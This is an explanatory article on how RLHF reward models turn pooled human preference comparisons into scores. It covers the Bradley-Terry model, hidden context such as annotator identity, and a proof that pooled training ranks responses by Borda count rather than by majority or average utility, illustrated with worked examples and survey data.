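# How pooled preference data hides contested questions from reward models

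## How human comparisons become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for the quality of the response. Developers of AI assistants train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a second model, the one that answers users. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Most reward models are therefore trained on preference comparisons, each of which records that a person preferred one of two responses to the same prompt.

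### From a prompt to a vote

Someone asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces parts of two responses. Response A is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, with style first and personal preference sixth. Response B says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator, someone who supplies such judgments for a dataset, reads both and says which is better. Suppose that three of four annotators prefer A and one prefers B (this vote is invented for illustration).

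Annotators usually record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. A common scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these judgments to a chosen and a rejected response before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest expressed preference and weighted the rest equally.

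The reduction loses information even when there is only one annotator. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Meta tried to keep some of this information in its Llama 2 models by requiring a larger score gap where the annotator's preference was strong. It dropped this requirement in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

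### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual reward model is a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects two scores to a vote. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of the two strengths, p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network outputs numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing through by e^(r_A) then gives

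P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) = σ(m), where m = r_A − r_B.

The model subtracts B's score from A's to get the margin, then passes the margin through the logistic function σ, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives A a predicted 50% chance of winning. With a margin of 1.39, e^(−1.39) is about 0.25, and 1 / 1.25 is 0.80, so the model predicts that A wins 80% of the time. A margin of 3 gives 95%.

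The Bradley-Terry model's prediction depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 2.39 and 1.00 yield the same prediction as scores of −5.00 and −6.39. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves the model unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. A single high or low score does not show whether people agree about the response.

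Training adjusts the network so that the votes in the data become as probable as possible. For one vote in favour of A, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(m),

and for one vote in favour of B it is −log(1 − σ(m)). This is binary cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a two-way classifier; as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, remarks, the reward model is learning to classify which response the annotator preferred. At a margin of 1.39 a vote for A costs 0.22 and a vote for B costs 1.61. Being wrong is expensive, and it gets more expensive as the margin grows. Developers typically run through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

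The formula is a rough assumption about people. It requires that choices depend only on the difference in score and that preferences do not run in circles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Real preferences violate both conditions, but the predicted probabilities can still be good. Bai and colleagues grouped test comparisons by score gap and checked how often the higher-scored response had won. For a model trained only on helpfulness judgments, the win rates matched the formula's predictions very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. They took this as a reason to trust the scores as a training signal. But an 80% win rate in such a check is calculated over many different pairs, so it does not show how a group of people would split if they all judged the same pair.

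### Three ways to store four votes

The formula takes one vote at a time, and the necklace question has four votes. A dataset can store them in three formats, and the format determines what any model later trained on the dataset could learn from them.

| Format | What the dataset holds | Loss at a margin of 1.39 | What is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | "A preferred", once | 0.22 | The vote for B |
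| Separate anonymous labels | Four comparisons: A, A, A, B | 0.57 on average | Who cast which vote |
| Soft label | "A preferred", with a vote share of 0.75 | 0.57 | Who voted, and how many did |

A hard label keeps only the winner, so a 3 to 1 vote and a 4 to 0 vote become the same record, and no training method can tell them apart. An even number of annotators can also produce ties, which somebody has to break by convention. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the majority labels of two groups of annotators who had judged the same pairs. The share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how he treated ties.

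With separate labels, every vote becomes its own training example. This preserves the dissent, since the model trains on the necklace pair four times with the majority's answer and once with the answer reversed. But the anonymous data doesn't record which votes came from the same person, so there is no way to tell whether the annotator who chose the short answer here chooses short answers everywhere.

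A soft label stores the vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other. The loss then mixes the two cases in proportion:

loss = −s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(m)), where s is the vote share.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use this form of the loss to analyse training with unlimited data, replacing s with the true probability of preferring A. With s = 0.75 and a margin of 1.39, the loss is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.61, or 0.57. Averaging the loss over the four separate labels gives the same number because the sum contains the same terms. However, the four separate labels count four times as much in training as a pair with one vote, while a soft label normally counts once, so 3 votes out of 4 and 75 out of 100 have the same effect on training.

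The reward model gets no information about who preferred what, or why, in any of the three formats. The annotator's identity is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model.

### From the score to the assistant

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is to pick the highest-scoring response from several. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees the top one. In rejection sampling, the developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and trains the assistant further on the best. Both methods use the order of the scores and ignore the margins, so the top response is chosen whether the model predicts that 51% or 99% of annotators would prefer it to the runner-up.

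Reinforcement learning does use the size of the margin, m. The assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty of strength β discourages drift from the assistant's starting point. The best attainable assistant under this penalty has a known form, which Raheja and Pochhi state as a theorem. Training to this optimum multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(m/β). Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give either necklace answer and the margin is 1.39. At β = 1, it ends up giving the long answer four times as often as the short one, which matches the predicted vote. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about a million to one. A modest predicted preference can therefore make the assistant give one answer almost every time. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move toward it.

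Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability during training, multiplied by a constant β, as the response's score. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and everything above about how votes are stored still applies.

### Three datasets

Much of the public evidence about split votes comes from a handful of datasets, because few others include several judgments of the same pair or a clear record of how annotators made those judgments.

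MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports 41,844 annotations in total and explains that annotators gave an overall preference and also judged which response was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless. An analyst can sometimes see which of these criteria matched an annotator's overall preference.

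Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 scored each response by itself rather than comparing responses. They rated helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues number from 1 to 5 and Wang and colleagues from 0 to 4. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores gives the preference. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped about 10% of the samples because those ratings still differed too much. Their vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. This filtering removed about half of all annotations and raised the agreement statistic for helpfulness (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.465 to 0.791.

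HelpSteer2 filtered out response pairs whose ratings differed too much, because noisy ratings can confuse a model about what a higher score means. The paper acknowledges that some of these differences may come from taste rather than error, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. The first release held 10,681 prompts with two responses each and only aggregated scores. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ratings for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The HelpSteer2 ratings include those for the pairs that the filter had removed, which brings its total to about 12,000 pairs.

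In HH-RLHF, a larger dataset from Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two candidate replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply they rejected counts as the better one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Two later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

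Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and at one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Developers commonly merge the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to train one reward model, and the merged data no longer shows which criterion the worker applied in each choice. The two criteria conflict enough that a model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

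### Where reward models stand in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code because a program can test the answer. With a rubric, a language model grades a response against written criteria. A language model can also supply the comparisons, a practice that goes back at least to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022).

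Reward models are still regularly used for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests a combination of a rule-based checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat. *RRC* (2026) trains its reward models on 40,500 comparisons from the HelpSteer3 collection, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues gathered new human judgments (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the prompts from HH-RLHF but not the human votes, and relies on an existing public reward model for all scoring. This last practice seems to be widespread. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the judge in the preference stage of training is more often a small network that predicts human preferences than a human.

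Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams avoid collecting human data because it is slow and expensive. A contract of about $500,000 is considered small. A team that downloads a reward model inherits its makers' handling of split votes, often without any record of what they did.

The opinions of the four people who judged the necklace answers become two scores before the assistant learns from them, and only the difference between the scores is meaningful. Can that difference show that people disagree?

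## Hidden context, or what shapes a label but never reaches the model

The 3 to 1 vote on the necklace answers has several possible explanations. The dissenting annotator may like short answers, she may have clicked the wrong button, or her employer may have told her to reward brevity. A reward model trained on the vote receives the same data in every case, without the reason for her dissent.

Researchers had studied parts of this problem for years, including disagreement among annotators and irrational choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought them together in 2023 under the name "hidden context".

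### The definition

Ordinary preference learning assumes that each response a has a utility u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with u(a, z), where z is the hidden context behind the judgment. The value of z can change from one judgment to the next. Once z is fixed, nothing is left to chance: the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The comparisons reveal only an average over z:

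P(a preferred to b) = E_z[O(a, b, z)],

where O is 1 if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), 0 if it is smaller and 1/2 if they are equal. E_z means the average over all values of z, weighted by how often each occurs.

Suppose z records whether an annotator wants detail. Three quarters do, and they value the long necklace answer at 5 and the short one at 3. The others value the long answer at 2 and the short one at 4. If each annotator picks the answer they value more, the long answer wins 75% of the time overall. It would win just as often if the first group valued the short answer at 4.9, or if there were only one kind of annotator, who wanted detail 75% of the time. We can't tell from the average how many kinds of annotator there are or how much any of them care.

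Whether something is hidden depends on the model's input. An annotator's profession is hidden context for a model that receives only prompts and responses, unless the developer adds it to the input.

### Four sources

An annotator may base a label on a fact that the model never receives. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine preferences that depend on the day of the week, with the date missing from the data. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more consequential example, the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits many people but not those with certain health conditions. If someone with high blood pressure asks the question and marks that answer down, the model receives the rating but not the reason for it. Hired annotators, by contrast, rarely receive much context about the task, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm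 Shift* (2024) points out, so they have to make assumptions, and nobody records those either.

A dataset may also merge judgments made by different criteria, as when developers pool the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Mixing whole datasets has the same effect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few describable features. They then estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points. Flippant jokes help a response on LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A model trained on both datasets without a label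 for the source has to fit contradictory votes.

The third source is differences between annotators, in which case z is the identity of the person who judged. In Community Alignment, a dataset that records identities, Movva and colleagues found a strong overall preference for bulleted lists over paragraphs, but estimated that 18% of annotators tend to prefer paragraphs. With the identities removed, those annotators' votes look like scattered exceptions to a general rule.

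The last source of hidden context is annotators' lapses and irrational choices. One can write a careless annotator's utility as u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is her settled opinion of the response and z(a) is a random slip, drawn afresh for each response. Other irrational choices are less random. The wording of a question, or the order in which the responses appear, can push many annotators' votes in the same direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate".

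### Too few votes, and harmless mistakes

Hidden context is different from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. If the true vote share is 0.75, a sample of four votes estimates it with a standard error of about 0.22, and a sample of 400 with an error of about 0.02. More votes of the same kind shrink the error towards zero, but the true share remains 0.75. Only a different kind of data, such as a record of who voted or why, could explain the split.

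The definition of hidden context includes random error, which, unlike other hidden context, can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors for all responses are independent and come from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, a reward model with unlimited data still ranks the responses by their average utility. The errors pull vote shares towards 50%, so the margins shrink, but the order stays the same. The proof no longer applies if errors are more common on some responses than on others, for instance because annotators skim long technical answers and read short ones properly.

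*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes a similar distinction. It traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separately classifies each cause as systematic or random, because only systematic variation has structure a model could learn.

### Misreadings and double meanings

Suppose an annotator overlooks the words "for a gift" in a prompt and picks the necklace answer that would help her shop for herself. Her misreading is hidden context, since it changed her vote and is not in the reward model's input. If a steady share of annotators skim the prompt, collecting more votes won't help, because the new votes will contain the same share of misreadings. These misreadings can do harm, since they favour whichever answer suits a person buying for herself. They don't reflect a dispute about the answers, though, as the annotator would presumably change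 her vote if someone pointed out the words she missed.

Zhang and colleagues reproduce a prompt from HelpSteer2, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other prints the command prompt of PostgreSQL, a database program, and waits. Two careful annotators can disagree about which response is better without either making a mistake, because each has settled on a different valid reading of the prompt. They might agree if the user had specified which reading they wanted.

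The problem is harder when the criterion is ambiguous rather than the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking these annotators the same question twice won't expose the ambiguity, since each applies their own definition consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions to fix such ambiguity, and keeping personalised models for real differences in values. But the two are hard to separate, because annotators weigh the trade-offs within "helpfulness" according to their values, as the same paper notes.

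Zhang and colleagues examined samples of split votes by hand and found that underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of those in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. One split can have several causes. Clearer prompts might settle more than a fifth of the splits, since users could also state the length they prefer, but many would remain.

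### Writing the context into the input

If missing information causes the problem, developers can try to supply it. The speaker in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the 2023 work, advises them to look closely at data where the scores vary widely and to represent more of the hidden context.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built reward models around this idea in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They start from a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most preference comparisons are not basic. The better answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on whether the person asking is a physicist or a five-year-old. A context-aware reward model therefore scores a response using both the prompt and a stated context. A person can supply the context as an instruction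 or a user profile, or another model can infer it from the prompt or the user's past choices.

This gives the model two ways to go wrong. Let m(c) be the true margin between two responses in the true context c, and e(c) the model's estimate of it. If the model assumes context g instead, its error obeys

|m(c) − e(g)| ≤ |m(c) − e(c)| + |e(c) − e(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose a child asks about the sky, and the true margin in favour of the simple answer is 2.0. The model would estimate 1.6 if it were told a child was asking, but it infers that the asker is a physicist and estimates −1.5. The total error is 3.5, with 0.4 from the first term and 3.1 from the second. A similar bound holds when several contexts are possible, with each weighted by its probability.

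A more detailed context makes the preferred response easier to predict, but the context itself is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is B". Prediction would then be trivial, but whoever supplies the context would already have to know which response is preferred.

To test prediction alone, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which each preference reverses under a second context. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response is preferred if the criterion is nutrition and history, and the other if it is the economics of the food industry. Without the context, every model scored about 50%, which the design guarantees. With the context, an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 87%, and a version fine-tuned on such examples scored 98.5%. The fine-tuned model scored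 96% when the context was a story about the user's situation rather than an explicit criterion.

The gains on real votes were much smaller. On conversations from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), adding a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That figure overstates the benefit of context, because a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote. Still, the gap suggests that inferring the context was harder than using it.

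A user's past choices can help a model infer their profile. For five invented user profiles, accuracy averaged 53% with no context, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo both played the users and inferred their profiles, and real people may be less consistent.

### When the model has the context and misuses it

Supplying the context does not guarantee that a model learns to use it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) included the labelling objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, in the input. They used a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels so that they could judge any prompt by either objective. When each objective appeared in training only with its own type of prompt, accuracy on the swapped pairings was just below 55%. The model could do well in training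 by recognising the type of prompt, without learning how the objective affected the label. Accuracy improved as they mixed prompts and objectives more evenly.

When people write the prompts they judge, their preferences can be linked to the kinds of questions they ask. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions and may also prefer technical answers, so the training data may contain no expert judgments of simple questions. For this reason, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts to annotators as the gold standard.

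Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a related failure in reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those comparisons to describe a user with the opposite tastes, but about 86% of previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the comparisons, which raised training accuracy in one case from 48% to 97%, but they may have relied on shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions. Letting each past choice adjust a small set of the model's weights, instead of only adding text to the prompt, improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over existing methods.

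If nobody recorded the context, a model can treat it as an unknown category. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes a fixed number of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and lets the mix of groups depend on the prompt.

### Agreeing on the context and still disagreeing

People may disagree even when the context is perfectly stated. Malaviya and colleagues added context to vague queries as a list of follow-up questions and answers, then asked three people to judge each pair of responses. Across three pairs of chatbots, average agreement with the majority was 66% to 71% without the context and 71% to 75% when the judges could see it. A 2 to 1 split counts as 67% on this measure, so an average of 75% would result if a quarter of the pairs were unanimous and the rest split 2 to 1. When the chatbots saw the context too, agreement was 74% to 76%. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant,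 with 100 queries per pair of chatbots. Carelessness or details missing from the added context may explain some of the remaining splits, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that context alone will produce consensus.

Adding a context c to the model's input removes c from the hidden context z, and the model then fits the average over whatever is left in z. The vote share goes to 0 or 1 if c was all that divided the annotators, but stays in between if they also differ in their values.

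In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says there are none. Telling the annotators that the user has an untrained puppy would not settle which response is better, because they can agree on every fact about the user and still disagree about hitting animals. If a developer added each annotator's view to the input, the reward model might predict every vote correctly, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to give a user who has expressed no view.

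Pitis and colleagues note that a developer with a separate score for each context can choose how to combine the scores. Ordinary pooled training combines them automatically, by a voting rule that follows from the loss.

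## The voting rule that pooled training follows

Pooled training follows Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Preference learning produces the same ranking from each response's average win rate against the others. The winner can differ from the response that most people prefer, and also from the one that benefits people most on average.

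### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company trains the chatbot on customers' votes on which answers are more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer answers about something else.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of customers gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% gain 10 units if it mentions the grant. Mentioning it then has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it out. But if all customers vote for the answer that suits them, leaving it out wins 80% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model fits that share with a reward margin of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of leaving it out.

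The margin doesn't depend on how much the low-income students gain. It would still be 1.39 if they gained 1,000 units each instead of 10. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to drop the information, which would spare most customers a small inconvenience but deprive the low-income students of advice on how to afford college.

With two answers, Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The two can differ once there are three.

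### Why the scores follow Borda count

Let A be a finite set of responses, and let p(a, b) be the share of votes that a wins against b, with p(a, a) set to 1/2. The Borda count of a is its average share:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b),

where |A| is the number of responses. The theorem is that the fitted score of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). It assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each response any score at all.

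The proof takes a few lines. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all pairs, plus a small penalty on the squares of the scores. (Without the penalty, a response that won every vote would get an infinite score.) At the minimum, a slight change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. The slope of the loss for one pair is the predicted vote share minus the observed one, so each response a must satisfy

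λr(a) + Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where r is the fitted score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side is |A| times the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) presents this equation as a result in its own right. Except for the effect of the penalty, the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate, but not necessarily the result of any particular contest between two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample. Response a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get 0 from a. Response c has a utility of 2 for everyone.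 Response a has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these people's votes, with a negligible penalty, gives the following predictions.

| Contest | Observed share for the first | Predicted share for the first |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 46% |
| a against c | 60% | 74% |
| b against c | 90% | 76% |

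The model's errors cancel out for each response. For example, a's actual win rates against b and c add up to 120 percentage points, as do the predicted rates of 46% and 74%. But the model ranks b first because b beats c so heavily, and so it predicts the wrong winner between a and b. The Borda counts are 0.60 for b, 0.57 for a and 0.33 for c.

Neither more data nor a larger network would correct this. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to the use of score differences, which require the margin of a over b plus the margin of b over c to equal the margin of a over c. The observed shares for the first two contests correspond to margins of 0.41 and 2.20. These add up to 2.60 (before rounding), so a would have to beat c 93% of the time, but it actually wins 60%. Wills and colleagues prove that score differences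 can exactly represent a set of preferences only if the margins add up in this way for every three responses. The preferences here violate that condition even though they contain no cycle.

Pooled votes can fail to fit any single Bradley-Terry model even when each annotator follows one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the example of two annotators who score three responses 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The misfit in this case is tiny and has little effect on the ranking. The first response wins 8.3% of votes against the third, while a Bradley-Terry model that matched the votes on the other two pairs would predict 8.1%.

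Shirali and colleagues also show that direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, follows Borda count. In both cases, the theorem describes the target of training with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. A real dataset often has only one pair of responses per prompt, and the network must infer the rest from other prompts. The theorem doesn't guarantee how accurate those inferences are.

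### When the ranking matches average utility

In the favourable case described in the previous section, random errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. If response a has a higher average utility than response b in this case, a wins at least as often as b against any third response, so a's Borda count is also higher.

The college-aid example violates both conditions. The utility of mentioning the grant is 8 above its average for a fifth of the customers and 2 below it for everyone else, while the utility of leaving it out stays within 0.8 of its average. The two utilities are also linked, because each customer gains from exactly one of the two answers.

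A second result from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains the direction of the error. Borda count can be rewritten as

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))],

where F_z converts the utility u(a, z) into a percentile among all the utilities that annotator z assigns (ties count half). Average utility is the same expression without F_z. Borda count therefore averages people's percentiles, and percentiles flatten out at the extremes. If someone's utilities follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation above their average is at the 84th percentile, 34 points above the middle. Moving from two standard deviations to four adds only about 2 points. A student who urgently needs the grant information can put it at the top of her list, but it can't count for more than that.

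Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Each response below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, a response was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. By the definition above, the Borda count climbs to 0.90 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45, because a response worth nothing half the time loses about half its comparisons. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average utility.

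### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Even a better training method can't always recover the ranking by average utility from the same votes. Suppose the low-income students gain 3 units from the grant information instead of 10. Mentioning it then has an average utility of 0.6, so leaving it out is better on average, at 0.8. The votes are still 80 to 20. A method that receives only the votes must return the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

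Real people may hesitate more when they care less, so the strength of their preferences can affect the pooled vote. If the customers followed the Bradley-Terry model, those with 1 unit at stake would vote to leave the grant out only 73% of the time, while those with 10 at stake would almost never vote against their interest. The overall vote for leaving it out would fall from 80% to 58%. But many different populations produce the same pooled vote, so we can't infer from it alone how much people care.

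Suppose two annotators each cast half the votes, and one response wins two thirds of the total. If both annotators choose it two thirds of the time, the average margin between the two responses' scores is 0.69. If one chooses it 99.7% of the time and the other 33.7%, the pooled share is the same but the average margin is 2.51. With the pooled share fixed, this margin grows without limit as the first annotator approaches certainty. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating average scores, the error can be arbitrarily large for some pair of Bradley-Terry annotators.

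Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to rankings and to any model in which the chance of a vote varies continuously with the difference in utility. One of their proofs adds indifferent people to the population. If the college customers make up 1% of a larger population, their gains are multiplied by 100, and the other 99% are indifferent, mentioning the grant is still better by 1.2 units on average, but the vote is now 49.7% to 50.3% against it. As the group gets smaller and its gains get larger, the votes become nearly indistinguishable from coin flips. The same can be done to a population with the opposite average ranking, so no sample size that depends only on the average utilities is large enough to tell the two populations apart reliably.

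These results rule out a method that works for every population. Both papers acknowledge that it may still be possible to recover the separate groups from anonymous votes, given assumptions about the population and enough different responses. If people instead rated each response, and the ratings were their true utilities on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would converge to the average utility. Knowing which votes came from the same person also helps, as the section on modelling each annotator explains.

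### The ranking depends on what else was in the pool

In the three-response example, a wins its direct contest with b, so removing c would put a ahead of b. The votes between a and b would not change.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal-sized groups that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The first group values response 1 at 6 and response 2 at 1, and the second values them at 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average value, 5 against 4.5, and a very slightly higher Borda count. Adding a third response that both groups value at 2 puts response 1 ahead on Borda count, 0.62 to 0.55, although neither group likes the third response best. The order changes because both groups prefer response 1 to the third response, whereas the first group prefers the third response to response 2.

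If a developer samples some responses more often than others, the fitted ranking follows a Borda count that weights each competing response by how often it appears, and even unlimited data won't remove this dependence on sampling frequency.

A pool can easily become lopsided because developers usually generate candidate responses with language models, which often produce near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-duplicates can substantially change the scores that standard training learns. In the example with a, b and c, adding two copies of a would restore a to first place, with a Borda count of 0.54 against 0.52 for b. They propose giving less weight in training to responses that resemble others. They tested this on language-model answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, and found that added duplicates affected the weighted version much less than the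 standard one.

Survey data provide some evidence of how often the pool matters for real opinions. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They grouped respondents by political leaning, inferred each group's utility for each answer option from how often the group chose it, and calculated Borda counts. Changing how often each option came up in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to alter the ranking. These figures are only a rough guide to preference datasets, because respondents were choosing survey answers rather than comparing pairs of chatbot responses.

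### When a middling answer wins

Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three equally large groups of people. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length.

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
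| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first and third groups each choose the medium summary over the short one 73% of the time, and the second group does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. By symmetry, annotators also choose the medium summary over the long one an average of 50.3% of the time, and the short and long summaries tie. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, even though it has the lowest average utility.

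The medium summary leads by a fitted margin of only 0.013. A margin that small would barely affect reinforcement learning unless the penalty on drift were very weak. Best-of-N sampling, which ignores margins, would pick the medium summary every time. If annotators always voted for the summary they preferred, the medium summary would win two thirds of the votes against each rival, and the margin would be 0.69.

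Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The 5,101 participants were 45% Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average utility favoured "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and people in neither party ranked second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question to illustrate the problem, and report that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers.

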